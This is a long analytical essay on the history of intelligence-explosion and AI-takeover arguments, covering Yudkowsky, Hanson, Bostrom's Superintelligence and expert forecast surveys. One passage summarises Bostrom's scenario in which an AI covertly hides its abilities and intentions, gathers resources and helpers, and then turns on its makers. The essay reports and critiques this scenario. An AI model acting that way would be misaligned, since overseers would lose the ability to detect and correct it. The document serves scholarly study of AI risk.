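| Fizzle | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Almost nothing |
| Combustion | 1.05 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 155 |
| Explosion | 2.3 | 100 | 230 | 529 | 1,217 | 180,115 |

Yudkowsky told a story about each. After a fizzle, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but hardly anyone bothers, because millions of von Neumanns achieve only slightly more than one and people are cheaper to produce. In a combustion, AIs take over a growing share of the world's mental work and the economy gradually speeds up, with no single AI contributing more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later defended his own version of a gradual takeoff.

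In Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence explosion, one AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more computing power, and becomes intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the products to build molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program that did not improve itself, largely solved the problem of predicting the structure of single proteins. No molecular factories followed. AlphaFold showed that a much narrower system could have an ability Yudkowsky had used to mark an AI's escape from human competition.

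Chalmers's proportionality thesis is also a claim about k. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, each gain is 1.1 times the one before, so k is 1.1. If the percentage halves with each generation instead, k is only a little above 0.5 and growth soon stops. The thesis states a requirement for an explosion but gives no reason to think machines will meet it.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could start the process without being better than people at everything, and that Good's ultraintelligent machine was far more than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it cannot write a computer science paper. He argued that an AI as able as von Neumann, and able to explore computer science more deeply than any human team, would almost certainly be enough if an explosion is possible at all, but that an improved optimizing compiler would not be.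 His best guess for the starting point was somewhere between the two. Such an AI might be very good at computer science and poor at manipulating people, which would make it closer to Machine C, the imaginary programmer, than to a machine that can do most jobs.

### Two kinds of takeoff

A high k does not by itself determine how many machines will take off. If AIs trade their improvements freely, returns can be high for the whole population while no AI can grow quickly alone. The paper therefore describes separate conditions for an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one.

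| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | AIs differ so much that projects can trade few improvements | AIs are similar enough to trade knowledge, code and methods freely |
| Projects | There are few leading projects | There are very many |
| Secrecy | Leaders publish little of their research | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Source of progress | One AI gets k above 1 through a basic advance nobody else has | Most of each AI's improvement comes from other AIs or published research |
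| Size of one AI | It can spread over more hardware and still pursue one set of goals | A large AI has to split into parts with goals of their own |
| Leads | A late jump in ability greatly widens the gap | Technologies appear gradually in many places and leads stay small |
| Laggards | The leader can shut them down or restrict them | They catch up cheaply, and leaders do not eliminate or absorb them |
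| Outcome | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

These conditions need not occur together. A few secretive projects might stay level with one another, and one project among thousands might still run away from the rest. A global takeoff might not include people. Yudkowsky noted that AIs could install one another's discoveries, while human brains have "no USB ports". People might be like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

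In his example of a local takeoff, the leading AI starts only seven days ahead of its rivals. It reaches superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology first, and the gap grows large enough for it to stop them. If two projects follow the same exponential path a week apart, whether that week matters depends on how fast ability is growing.

| Time for ability to double | How far ahead a seven-day lead puts the leader |
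|---|---|
| One year | About 1 percent |
| One month | About 18 percent |
| One day | 128 times as able |

If the doubling time is constant, the ratio between the leader and its rival never changes. A week's lead becomes impossible to close only if the doubling time falls to days or less, or if some threshold gives the first project to cross it a decisive advantage. This is why Hanson kept asking for evidence about speed. Still, the scenario shows that a lead may look harmless for years before it matters, so the fact that rivals have always been close is weak evidence about what will happen when growth speeds up.

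### One machine as an expectation

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local takeoff. He wrote that he usually used the singular for whatever goes foom, mostly because he expected returns on cognitive reinvestment to be large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about everything else. In an extreme case that he did not find plausible, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. No competitor is likely to find the trick in that time, so one machine wins no matter how many projects there are or how much they share.

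Yudkowsky was also impressed, though less so, by how different and incompatible the AI designs of the time were, a point on which Hanson had partly persuaded him. Chess programs had improved faster after programmers began to publish their code, and Yudkowsky came to think that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable". He added that the result might depend on policy, if people could give one well-intentioned project enough money, computers and talent to stay ahead.

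The paper's definitions don't specify how many machines would be involved. Yudkowsky explains in a footnote that he prefers "agencies" to "agents" for smarter-than-human systems because the word includes well-coordinated groups. His working description of self-improvement covers "an AI or AI population", and its methods include earning money to buy more computer time. He forecast a single machine and gave reasons for it, but somebody could accept everything he said about k and still expect a thousand machines.

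A group still has to be well coordinated to act as one agency. A thousand AIs that share goals and pool their discoveries could be as dangerous as a single large one, but if they belong to competing firms, they might improve just as fast without any of them being able to take control.

Hanson's own 1998 model of AI-driven growth also left out machines faster or cleverer than people, treating machines only as a supply of workers that grew cheaper over time. Yudkowsky thought that faster minds, larger minds and above all better-designed ones would matter far more than a greater number of them, just as hiring nine women does not produce a baby in one month. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he considered it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought this omission would make the forecast too low, although he had no numbers of his own to replace it.

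### Diminishing returns

Chess was one of the few activities in which both sides could measure progress. As a program's computing power grows exponentially, its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises in roughly equal steps, which looks like the fizzle. Yudkowsky also compared Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The newer program used about a fifth of the computing power and, on those ratings, would be expected to take about 95 percent of the points in a match, because people had written a much better program in the meantime. Returns on hardware can therefore diminish while returns on design are large, though chess ratings do not show whether this holds for intelligence in general.

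In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth. He criticizes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He says such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and processes run into bottlenecks and resource shortages. In areas such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements.

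Thorstad's best-known example comes from economists led by Nicholas Bloom, who found that by the 2010s the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that returns per researcher fall, but it does not show that k is below 1 once computers do the research. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which is roughly a millionfold increase. If the supply of machine researchers had grown even a thousandth as much, it would have grown faster than the number needed. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Intel, whose spending on research and factories rose more slowly than the power of its chips.

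The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose a tenth of the time needed to develop a new chip goes to building equipment and running physical tests that no amount of thinking can shorten. Even if machines do the rest instantly, development is only ten times as fast, and a five-year project still takes six months. Yudkowsky recognized the problem and expected AIs to look first for software improvements that avoid such delays. Whether there are enough such improvements to carry an AI far beyond its rivals is an empirical question, and no one could settle it from the fossil record or the history of the economy.

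## 2014: Bostrom's route from self-improvement to control of the world

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, combined the arguments of the previous fifteen years into a single sequence in which a machine reaches roughly human ability, improves quickly, pulls ahead of every rival and becomes able to take control of the world. Bostrom hardly uses the term "AGI", though people often describe the book as being about it. In the three chapters on takeoff and takeover, "artificial general intelligence" occurs twice, once about researchers whom governments might watch and once about why IQ scores can't usefully measure a superhuman machine. The abbreviation labels one group in a table of survey results, and the index has no entry for it. Commentators may have contributed to the impression that the book is about AGI. Goertzel (2015), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, restated the main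 claims in terms of "human-level AGI".

Bostrom relies on three other terms:

- *Human-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition comes from expert surveys and is close to the economic sense of AGI.
- *Superintelligence* is any intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". It could be a program, a software copy of a brain or even a very well-organized group, and it need not be conscious.
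- *Seed AI* is Yudkowsky's term. In Bostrom's account, a seed AI is easy to improve and good at making a system more intelligent.

Bostrom drops the word "singularity" because he thought it had picked up too many confused and techno-utopian meanings. None of his three definitions mentions goals or rivals. He therefore has to argue that the AI would be a strategic actor, and each step of that argument can fail separately.

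Bostrom marks the stages of the takeoff by a machine's general intellectual ability. The takeoff begins at the "human baseline", the intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country in 2014. It passes the "civilization baseline", where the machine equals all of humanity combined, and ends far above that, at "strong superintelligence". A representative adult cannot design AI systems, so a machine at the human baseline might contribute nothing to its own improvement, while a seed AI might contribute a great deal even if it is still below the baseline at most things. The route from self-improvement to control of the world works most smoothly if one machine becomes a good worker, a good all-round thinker and a good AI designer at about the same time.

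### The growth equation

Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* here means the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve, and it can fall as well as rise. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy while there are edges to find, then gets harder, then easier again as the last gaps close.

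He called the equation qualitative because nobody had said how to measure intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. It is also close to a definition, since recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress. It is useful because it splits a vague question about speed into two questions, how much effort there will be and how quickly the easy gains will run out.

Bostrom worked through two cases. In one, recalcitrance stays constant at R, and the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I. Then

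dI/dt = I/R, which gives I = A × e^(t/R)

where A is the starting intelligence and t is time. This is ordinary exponential growth. If R is 13 months, intelligence doubles every 9 months indefinitely.

In the other case, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. People outside the system supply a constant effort c, and at first they supply nearly all of it. Intelligence then grows at the rate c × I, and Bostrom set c so that it doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Eventually the AI's own effort equals c as well. From that moment

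dI/dt = (c + I) × I

and after t months the AI's intelligence is 2^(t/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(t/18)) times what it was. At 18 months the bottom of that fraction reaches zero, so the model gives infinite intelligence on a definite date. In reality, as he noted, physical limits would intervene first.

Every case in the table starts at the same speed. The last column adds a pessimistic case for comparison, in which recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence and growth is linear.

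| Intelligence relative to the start | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 months | 7.5 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 18 months | 12.2 months | 39 months |
| 8 times | 27 months | 14.9 months | 91 months |
| 16 times | 36 months | 16.4 months | 195 months |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 years | 17.97 months | About 1,080 years |

Three machines that look alike in their first few months end up centuries apart only because their recalcitrance curves differ. Bostrom conceded that the curve is "not yet well characterized" around the human level.

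His falling curve also rests on the doubtful historical assumption that roughly constant effort kept up the 18-month doubling. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold. Since transistor counts rose a millionfold, recalcitrance fell by a factor of about 56,000 instead of a million. That is still steep enough for runaway growth in the model if an AI's design skill grows in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, but nobody has shown that it does.

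### The crossover and the three speeds

Bostrom divided the effort applied to a system into three parts, supplied by the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world. In the falling case, he called the point where the system's own effort exceeds the other two combined the *crossover*. Before the crossover, a more capable system attracts more money and engineers, but afterwards any gain in its ability also increases most of the effort behind the next gain.

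He sorted takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different policies, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and security measures that already exist |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they prepared in advance |

Early in the chapter, Bostrom wrote that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive". By the end, he considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but wrote that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

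Bostrom argued that effort will grow, first because success attracts investment and then because the AI joins the work of improving itself. He also argued that recalcitrance may drop near the human level. If one missing insight has held a project back, finding it may take the machine from well below human ability to well above it. Owners may also be able to buy far more computers for a program that has proved itself, although this is much cheaper for software that runs on a PC than for software that already fills a supercomputer. Bostrom also imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and within a few weeks has mastered the Library of Congress and knows far more than any person.

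*Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics*, a page from an online reading group on the book, includes a comment that this case is weak because spare hardware and unread text can give a machine only a single boost, and developers will probably have used them up before it reaches the human level. The criticism has held up at least for text, since language models were trained on much of the internet as they improved. Bostrom had allowed for this by saying that the boost depends on the AI not having already absorbed the material. Without that boost, his case rests mostly on the claim that the AI's own effort will grow enormously.

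### From a fast takeoff to a lead

The speed of a takeoff matters to Bostrom mainly because it affects the gap between competing projects. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country trailed the first by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If rival AI projects are that far apart, a takeoff lasting a few days will be over before the runner-up begins its own. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and a moderate takeoff could produce either result.

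Two projects may finish far apart even if their takeoffs overlap. In one of his examples, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead, it finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He compared them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the one in front reaches the top and starts down the other side.

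Bostrom accepted that followers usually benefit from imitating the leader, which would narrow the gap between them. But a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, and the leader may be able to prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company does, since its parts have no separate interests and no rival can hire them away.

Bostrom thought governments could disrupt this scenario. A state that saw a takeoff coming would probably nationalize the project, and a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one. He was less sure that states would see a takeoff coming, because a small team or even one person might be able to build a seed AI based on a few simple principles, and intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard.

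Hanson read the book in 2014 and thought Bostrom had hardly addressed the main difficulty, which is that the rest of the world is also trying to improve its software. To take over, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson could not see what would give a small project that advantage. If better software helps people make better software, it helps those outside the project too. A project can hide its discoveries to keep others from building on them, but it then gives up the income from selling them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square.

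This problem is easy to overlook because the definition of the crossover compares the AI's effort with the effort others put into that system, and leaves out work on rival systems. Suppose ten equal laboratories each have an AI that does 60 percent of the work on its own successor. All ten are past the crossover, but none is gaining on the others. The civilization baseline would be a better test of whether one system can get ahead of the rest of the world, but a project could pass the crossover long before reaching that baseline.

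Hanson's picture of minds as thousands of parts that improve one by one also has a weakness. Language models have since acquired many skills from one general training method, so a project need not improve each skill by hand. That makes a sudden broad gain easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain why only one project would have it.

### From a lead to a singleton

A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technological and other advantages are enough to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom's conclusion also requires the project to use this ability to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

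Bostrom had defined singletons broadly in his 2005 essay. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that discreetly guarantees security and does nothing else. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone followed and enforced it and it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole society. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonize space. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

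In the essay, he thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He had several routes in mind, including a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies. A catastrophe might hasten that trend, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Someone could therefore accept the forecast because of the trend without accepting any claim about self-improving machines.

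Bostrom considered a case where a country with a great advantage held back. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve this monopoly. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would control nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, and no singleton formed. Bostrom listed what holds human organizations back and argued that an AI might lack each of these restraints.

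| What restrains people | Why it might not restrain an AI |
|---|---|
| Extra resources matter less and less to them, so a state won't bet all its territory on a 10 percent chance of ten times as much | Its goal may value every additional unit equally |
| They settle for "good enough", or refuse certain acts whatever the benefit | It may simply maximize |
| They cannot tell how a seizure of power would turn out | It may foresee the result better |
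| Conspirators fear that a smaller group among them will turn on the rest | A single unified agent has no factions |
| Conquest is expensive in lives, money and reputation | A large enough technological lead could make it cheap |

The first two restraints depend entirely on the goals and decision rules the designers produce. The fourth disappears only if the AI is a single agent, because a thousand copies with slightly different aims would have the same problem as the conspirators.

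### Six superpowers

Bostrom next asked what a superintelligence could do with its intelligence. He named six tasks that matter for power and said that a system which "sufficiently excels" at one of them has the corresponding *superpower*:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself and other systems smarter
- strategizing, or planning for distant goals against intelligent opposition
- social manipulation
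- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity.

A system has a superpower, such as technology research, only if it is substantially better in that area than the rest of civilization combined. As Bostrom pointed out, this means that at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time. So when he says that a full-blown superintelligence would have all six, he is already assuming that it has no equal. If two superintelligences were evenly matched, neither would have any of the six, even if both were far more capable than people.

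He also argued that an agent needs little ability to succeed if nobody opposes it. A patient singleton that took care to avoid extinction could eventually colonize much of the reachable universe starting from today's technology. Twenty thousand years ago, people with stone axes and fire were perhaps already well placed to survive to the present. Much of the machine's power in the later stages of the argument likewise comes from having no serious opponent, so the argument depends heavily on the earlier claim about the machine's lead.

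### From designing AI to everything else

A seed AI needs to be good at improving AI, but taking over the world also requires strategy, persuasion and practical engineering. Bostrom connected the two through *indirect reach*, which is what a system could do after building the abilities it lacks. With enough skill at intelligence amplification, he argued, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". It could write itself new modules as needed, such as for empathy or political judgement, so a system that started with poor social skills might soon improve them.

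At this step, Machine C, the imaginary programmer from the first section, becomes a strategic actor. The argument depends on this step more than Bostrom's few sentences about it suggest. He says that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, assuming we can eventually build one. But we plainly lack its abilities now, so having a skill within indirect reach means only that it can be acquired, whether in an afternoon or a century.

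Some skills could take much longer to improve than others. A program can test a faster search routine thousands of times an hour, but it needs real negotiations, or a very accurate model of the people in them, to find out whether it has become better at negotiating. A machine that had read a great deal about human behaviour might need less practice than a person, but improving its code would not give it facts about a particular government or laboratory.

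Bostrom conceded part of this. He found it "not clear" whether a machine could have some superpowers and remain for a significant time without the others. He could imagine an AI that was brilliant at molecular engineering and incompetent at everything else, though he suspected that engineering in practice also requires understanding what users want and dealing with unexpected faults. This is a reasonable argument that an AI that does engineering needs some breadth, but it gives much less reason to expect superhuman political skill.

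The takeover scenario then has four stages:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Its intelligence soars, and it uses intelligence amplification to gain the other five superpowers.
3. *Covert preparation.* It makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and intentions, and gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
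4. *Overt implementation.* Once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It may attack people directly, or simply put the Earth's resources to its own uses and destroy their habitat in the process.

Bostrom warned readers not to focus on the details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could invent. The order of the stages matters more, because the AI gains its decisive abilities in stage 2, before it has to deal with the outside world. If it had to learn persuasion or strategy by practising on people, it would be acting in public while still weak, and its owners would have a chance to notice.

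In the scenario, power also passes from the project to the machine. A project that controls the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but Bostrom thought the machine might assert itself against its makers too. He left the question of why it would want to for the next chapter, which restates the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

### Possible, likely, and what kind of machine

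Goertzel did not dispute the speed, and expected the gap between a human-level machine and a transformed world to be well under 16 years. He objected, as he had to the "Scary Idea" in 2010, that Bostrom proves that terrible outcomes are possible and then writes as though they were likely. The chapter on disaster is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and there is no matching chapter on utopia. In a passage on fast takeoffs, Bostrom writes that people might notice nothing "before the game is already lost", as if a fast takeoff could only go badly. Goertzel also asked whether the "wide range" of goals that Bostrom says would lead to similar behaviour means 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent.

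In discussing restraints, Bostrom writes that diminishing returns "need not hold for AIs", and two sentences later that an AI "might therefore be more likely" to gamble on world control. This is a fair comparison with people, because if humans nearly always have a restraint that machines may lack, machines are on average more dangerous in that respect. But it does not establish how dangerous they are.

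Small doubts about each step also add up in an argument this long. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* lays out the book's reasoning as numbered premises, one of which is that some superintelligent agent is likely to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. That premise combines at least three claims: the leader stays ahead of imitators, nobody interrupts it in time, and skill at AI design brings the other skills with it. If each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent.

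In the preface, Bostrom wrote that many of his points were "probably wrong", that he had placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately, and that readers should add a general allowance for error. He still thought the alternative views were worse, above all the view that people could safely ignore superintelligence for now. The book also has a chapter on worlds with many competing machines. Even a modest probability of losing control of the future would justify much of the work he recommends, so Goertzel's criticism weakens the case for studying the problem less than it weakens the impression that doom is the normal result.

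Goertzel also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw every AI as a reward maximizer, a system built to get the highest possible score on some fixed measure, and so mistook the dangers of one design for dangers of AI in general. Bostrom's example is a machine that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into a grin. Goertzel saw this as an argument against giving machines such crude instructions. In his view, an AI that picked up human values through long contact with people might still learn the wrong lessons, but it would not fail in that way. He preferred the account of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe intelligence as an open-ended process in which many interacting parts organize themselves without a preset goal.

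He added that in a contest between powerful machines, one that always preserves its goals might lose to one that can build any successor. This is a good objection to the idea that goal preservation always helps an agent survive. But it should give people little comfort, because a machine that drops its old goals to win has no particular reason to keep the ones that protected us.

Bostrom also considered other designs. One chapter compares "oracles" that answer questions, "genies" that carry out a command and wait for the next, "sovereigns" that pursue broad aims on their own, and tools. The takeover scenario requires a system like a sovereign, or another design that comes to behave like one.

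## 2012 to 2016: forecasts about jobs used in arguments about takeover

The path to world control that Bostrom describes starts with a machine of roughly human ability, so anyone who takes it seriously will want to know when such a machine might exist. Between 2012 and 2016, the best-known answers came from forecasts about jobs. A researcher can check whether a machine does a paralegal's work without first defining intelligence. But these forecasts were about when machines could do people's jobs, while the warnings that accompanied them were often about a machine that could take over.

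### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they do acceptably measures how far the field has progressed. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample list of jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Nilsson argued that human-level AI must be able to do all of these jobs, since humans do, though he expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate them all. In a set of lecture slides, he presented the employment test as one way to tell whether a computer is intelligent, alongside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

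Nilsson then relaxed the test so that machines need only be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* (2014) distinguishes AI that matches people at any cost from AI that matches them at the cost of a human worker. A machine that did a paralegal's work for $10,000 an hour would pass Nilsson's relaxed test but would be too expensive to replace paralegals.

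Nilsson argued that researchers should build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of automating jobs one at a time. He claimed that real human-level AI could do most paid work. But the ability to do most paid work doesn't imply human-level AI, because a large enough collection of specialized programs, such as Machine A, the imaginary office suite, could do a great many jobs and still be unable to learn a new one.

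In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues took Nilsson's statement as a "pragmatic" goal for AGI research. The twelve authors, who included Goertzel and Hall, thought human intelligence was too varied to devise a detailed measure of it. They also required that a system take on new tasks without reprogramming, which would rule out the office suite. Their goal therefore combines the economic sense of AGI with the research-program sense.

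The most obvious worry about a machine that passes Nilsson's test concerns wages. The Foresight Institute page quotes Hanson's remark that technologists expect machines to do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on. The page suggests building robots whose strengths differ from ours. People who are worse than robots at everything could then still gain, by the law of comparative advantage, if they specialized in the work where they are least far behind and traded. The law guarantees only that trade benefits both sides, so the wage could still be too low to live on. It also assumes that the machines trade with people, but a strategic actor would be dangerous because it could take what it wanted instead.

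### MIRI's definitions of 2013

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) announced Yudkowsky's report on returns to cognitive reinvestment in April of that year. In August MIRI published a blog post on a more basic question. MIRI's *What is AGI?* compares four tests for whether AGI has arrived, in what its author took to be increasing order of difficulty:

1. The Turing test, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A program has to convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation that includes sound and pictures.
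2. The coffee test. A robot goes into an average American house and works out how to make coffee.
3. The robot college student test. A robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do, and gets its degree.
4. Nilsson's employment test.

The author leaned towards the employment test and suggested running it with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. No person could pass a long list of these exams, but an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train itself to pass them all.

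This doesn't fit well with another example in the post. To show what AGI is not, the author imagined a "Kludge AI" that a team builds by combining the best specialized programs of the day. It is superhuman at a few tasks, terrible at most, and can't necessarily apply what it learns in one area to another. But if the team kept adding programs until there was one for every job on the list, the Kludge AI would pass all the exams and still be unable to apply what it learns in one area to another.

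The post also warns against trusting any test too much. Good wrote in 1976 that a grandmaster-strength chess program would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Computers had overtaken the best human players about 15 years before the post appeared, yet its author still thought AGI was several decades away. A test based on jobs could mislead people in the same way if machines turn out to do those jobs by methods that don't generalize.

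None of the four tests measures whether a machine can redesign itself, what its goals are, or how far ahead of its rivals it is. Earlier in the year, MIRI had written in *What is Intelligence?* that people care most about whether an AI performs well enough to replace human workers "or" well enough to improve itself without help. These are separate thresholds, and a machine might reach either one first. Yudkowsky's report even allows for an intelligence explosion that begins with an AI that would fail the employment test.

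The same post explains why MIRI used the word "AGI" so freely. It treats "AGI" and "human-level AI" as interchangeable, but describes a shift to using "AGI" almost exclusively, because many AI researchers objected to any mention of "human-level" and had no objection to "general". This was a sensible way to keep those researchers engaged. But it also meant that MIRI, an organization best known for warning about self-improving machines, tied AI researchers' own term for their goal to a job test.

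### Sotala and Yampolskiy: a forecast and a warning

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is a survey of proposals for dealing with that risk. The journal put it online in December 2014, and Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, had announced an earlier version as a technical report. The abstract begins with many researchers' forecast that humanity will create AGI within 20 to 100 years, followed by a warning that AGI may do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. A reader of only these two sentences may well conclude that the researchers had forecast the arrival of a dangerous machine.

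In the body of the paper, AGI means a system that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. This is close to the research-program sense. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that AGIs might outcompete people for jobs, but set this aside to focus on AGIs that act in ways their makers did not intend. They give two separate arguments that such systems could be catastrophic.

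The first argument starts from the claim that AGIs could do most jobs better than people. Businesses and governments would therefore hand over more and more work to them, including making decisions. The AGIs might obey at first, but people would find them increasingly hard to replace, even if they stopped obeying. This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a single leading AGI.

The second argument is that AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe three ways this could happen. There might already be enough cheap hardware to run millions of copies of the first AGI when it is built, machines might design faster and faster chips for themselves, or an AGI might design a more intelligent AGI and start an intelligence explosion. Only the third closely resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI.

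They also explain how a slow takeoff could turn into a fast one. Suppose machines do their share of AI development instantly, so only the human share takes time. When people do half the work, development is twice as fast as before, which looks manageable. When they do 1 percent of it, development is 100 times as fast. An observer who extrapolated from the first half of this process would badly underestimate the second.

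The survey belongs to a literature in which both the words and their uses kept changing.

| Text | Main word | What it means there | What the writers do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's mailing-list post, 1999 | Seed AI | A program that understands and rewrites its own code | Describe a machine Yudkowsky hoped to build |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | AGI | A system with some autonomy that solves varied problems, including new ones | Name a field of research |
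| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | AI, with "AGI" only in the titles of works they cite | A machine that improves itself and tends to maximize some goal | Warn of human extinction |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | AI, with "AGI" as an occasional synonym | An efficient optimizer in many domains that reinvests its gains | Ask how fast it would grow |
| MIRI, August 2013 | AGI | For the time being, a machine that can do economically important jobs | Answer the complaint that nobody has defined AGI |
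| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014 | AGI | A system at or above human level in many domains, including new ones | Report forecasts and sort responses to the risk |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | HLMI, seed AI, superintelligence | A machine that can do most jobs, one that improves itself, and one far beyond people | Mark the stages of one argument |

Only Bostrom's book has a separate term for each threshold. Each term in the other six rows either covers one threshold or fails to distinguish between several, so a reader who applies a date from one text to another has to check which kind of machine the date refers to.

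### The Müller-Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked experts to forecast dates, partly for use in Bostrom's book. They avoided the term "AGI" in their questions because they thought it would associate the questionnaire with particular groups and opinions (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). MIRI, by contrast, had adopted the term because it provoked fewer objections.

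Müller and Bostrom asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the job-based threshold that Bostrom also used in his book. A machine reaches it when it matches "a typical human" in most professions. They chose "high-level" because many researchers resisted "human-level", though the abbreviation later came to stand for "human-level machine intelligence". They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. One expert wrote that they could not tell what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer.

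"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" invited four groups to respond. It first asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. It then asked how likely it was that, within 2 years of HLMI or within 30, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses" every human in most professions. The last three columns of the table give medians.

| Group | Responses | Year with an even chance of HLMI | Far beyond people within 2 years | Far beyond people within 30 years |
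|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Across all respondents, the median year was 2022 for a 10 percent chance of HLMI, 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The 2040 median is earlier than that of three of the four groups because people from the AGI conferences gave more than two fifths of the answers. Müller and Bostrom left out "never" answers, which 7 people gave for an even chance and 28 for a 90 percent chance. Counting those 28 would move the 90 percent median later than 2075.

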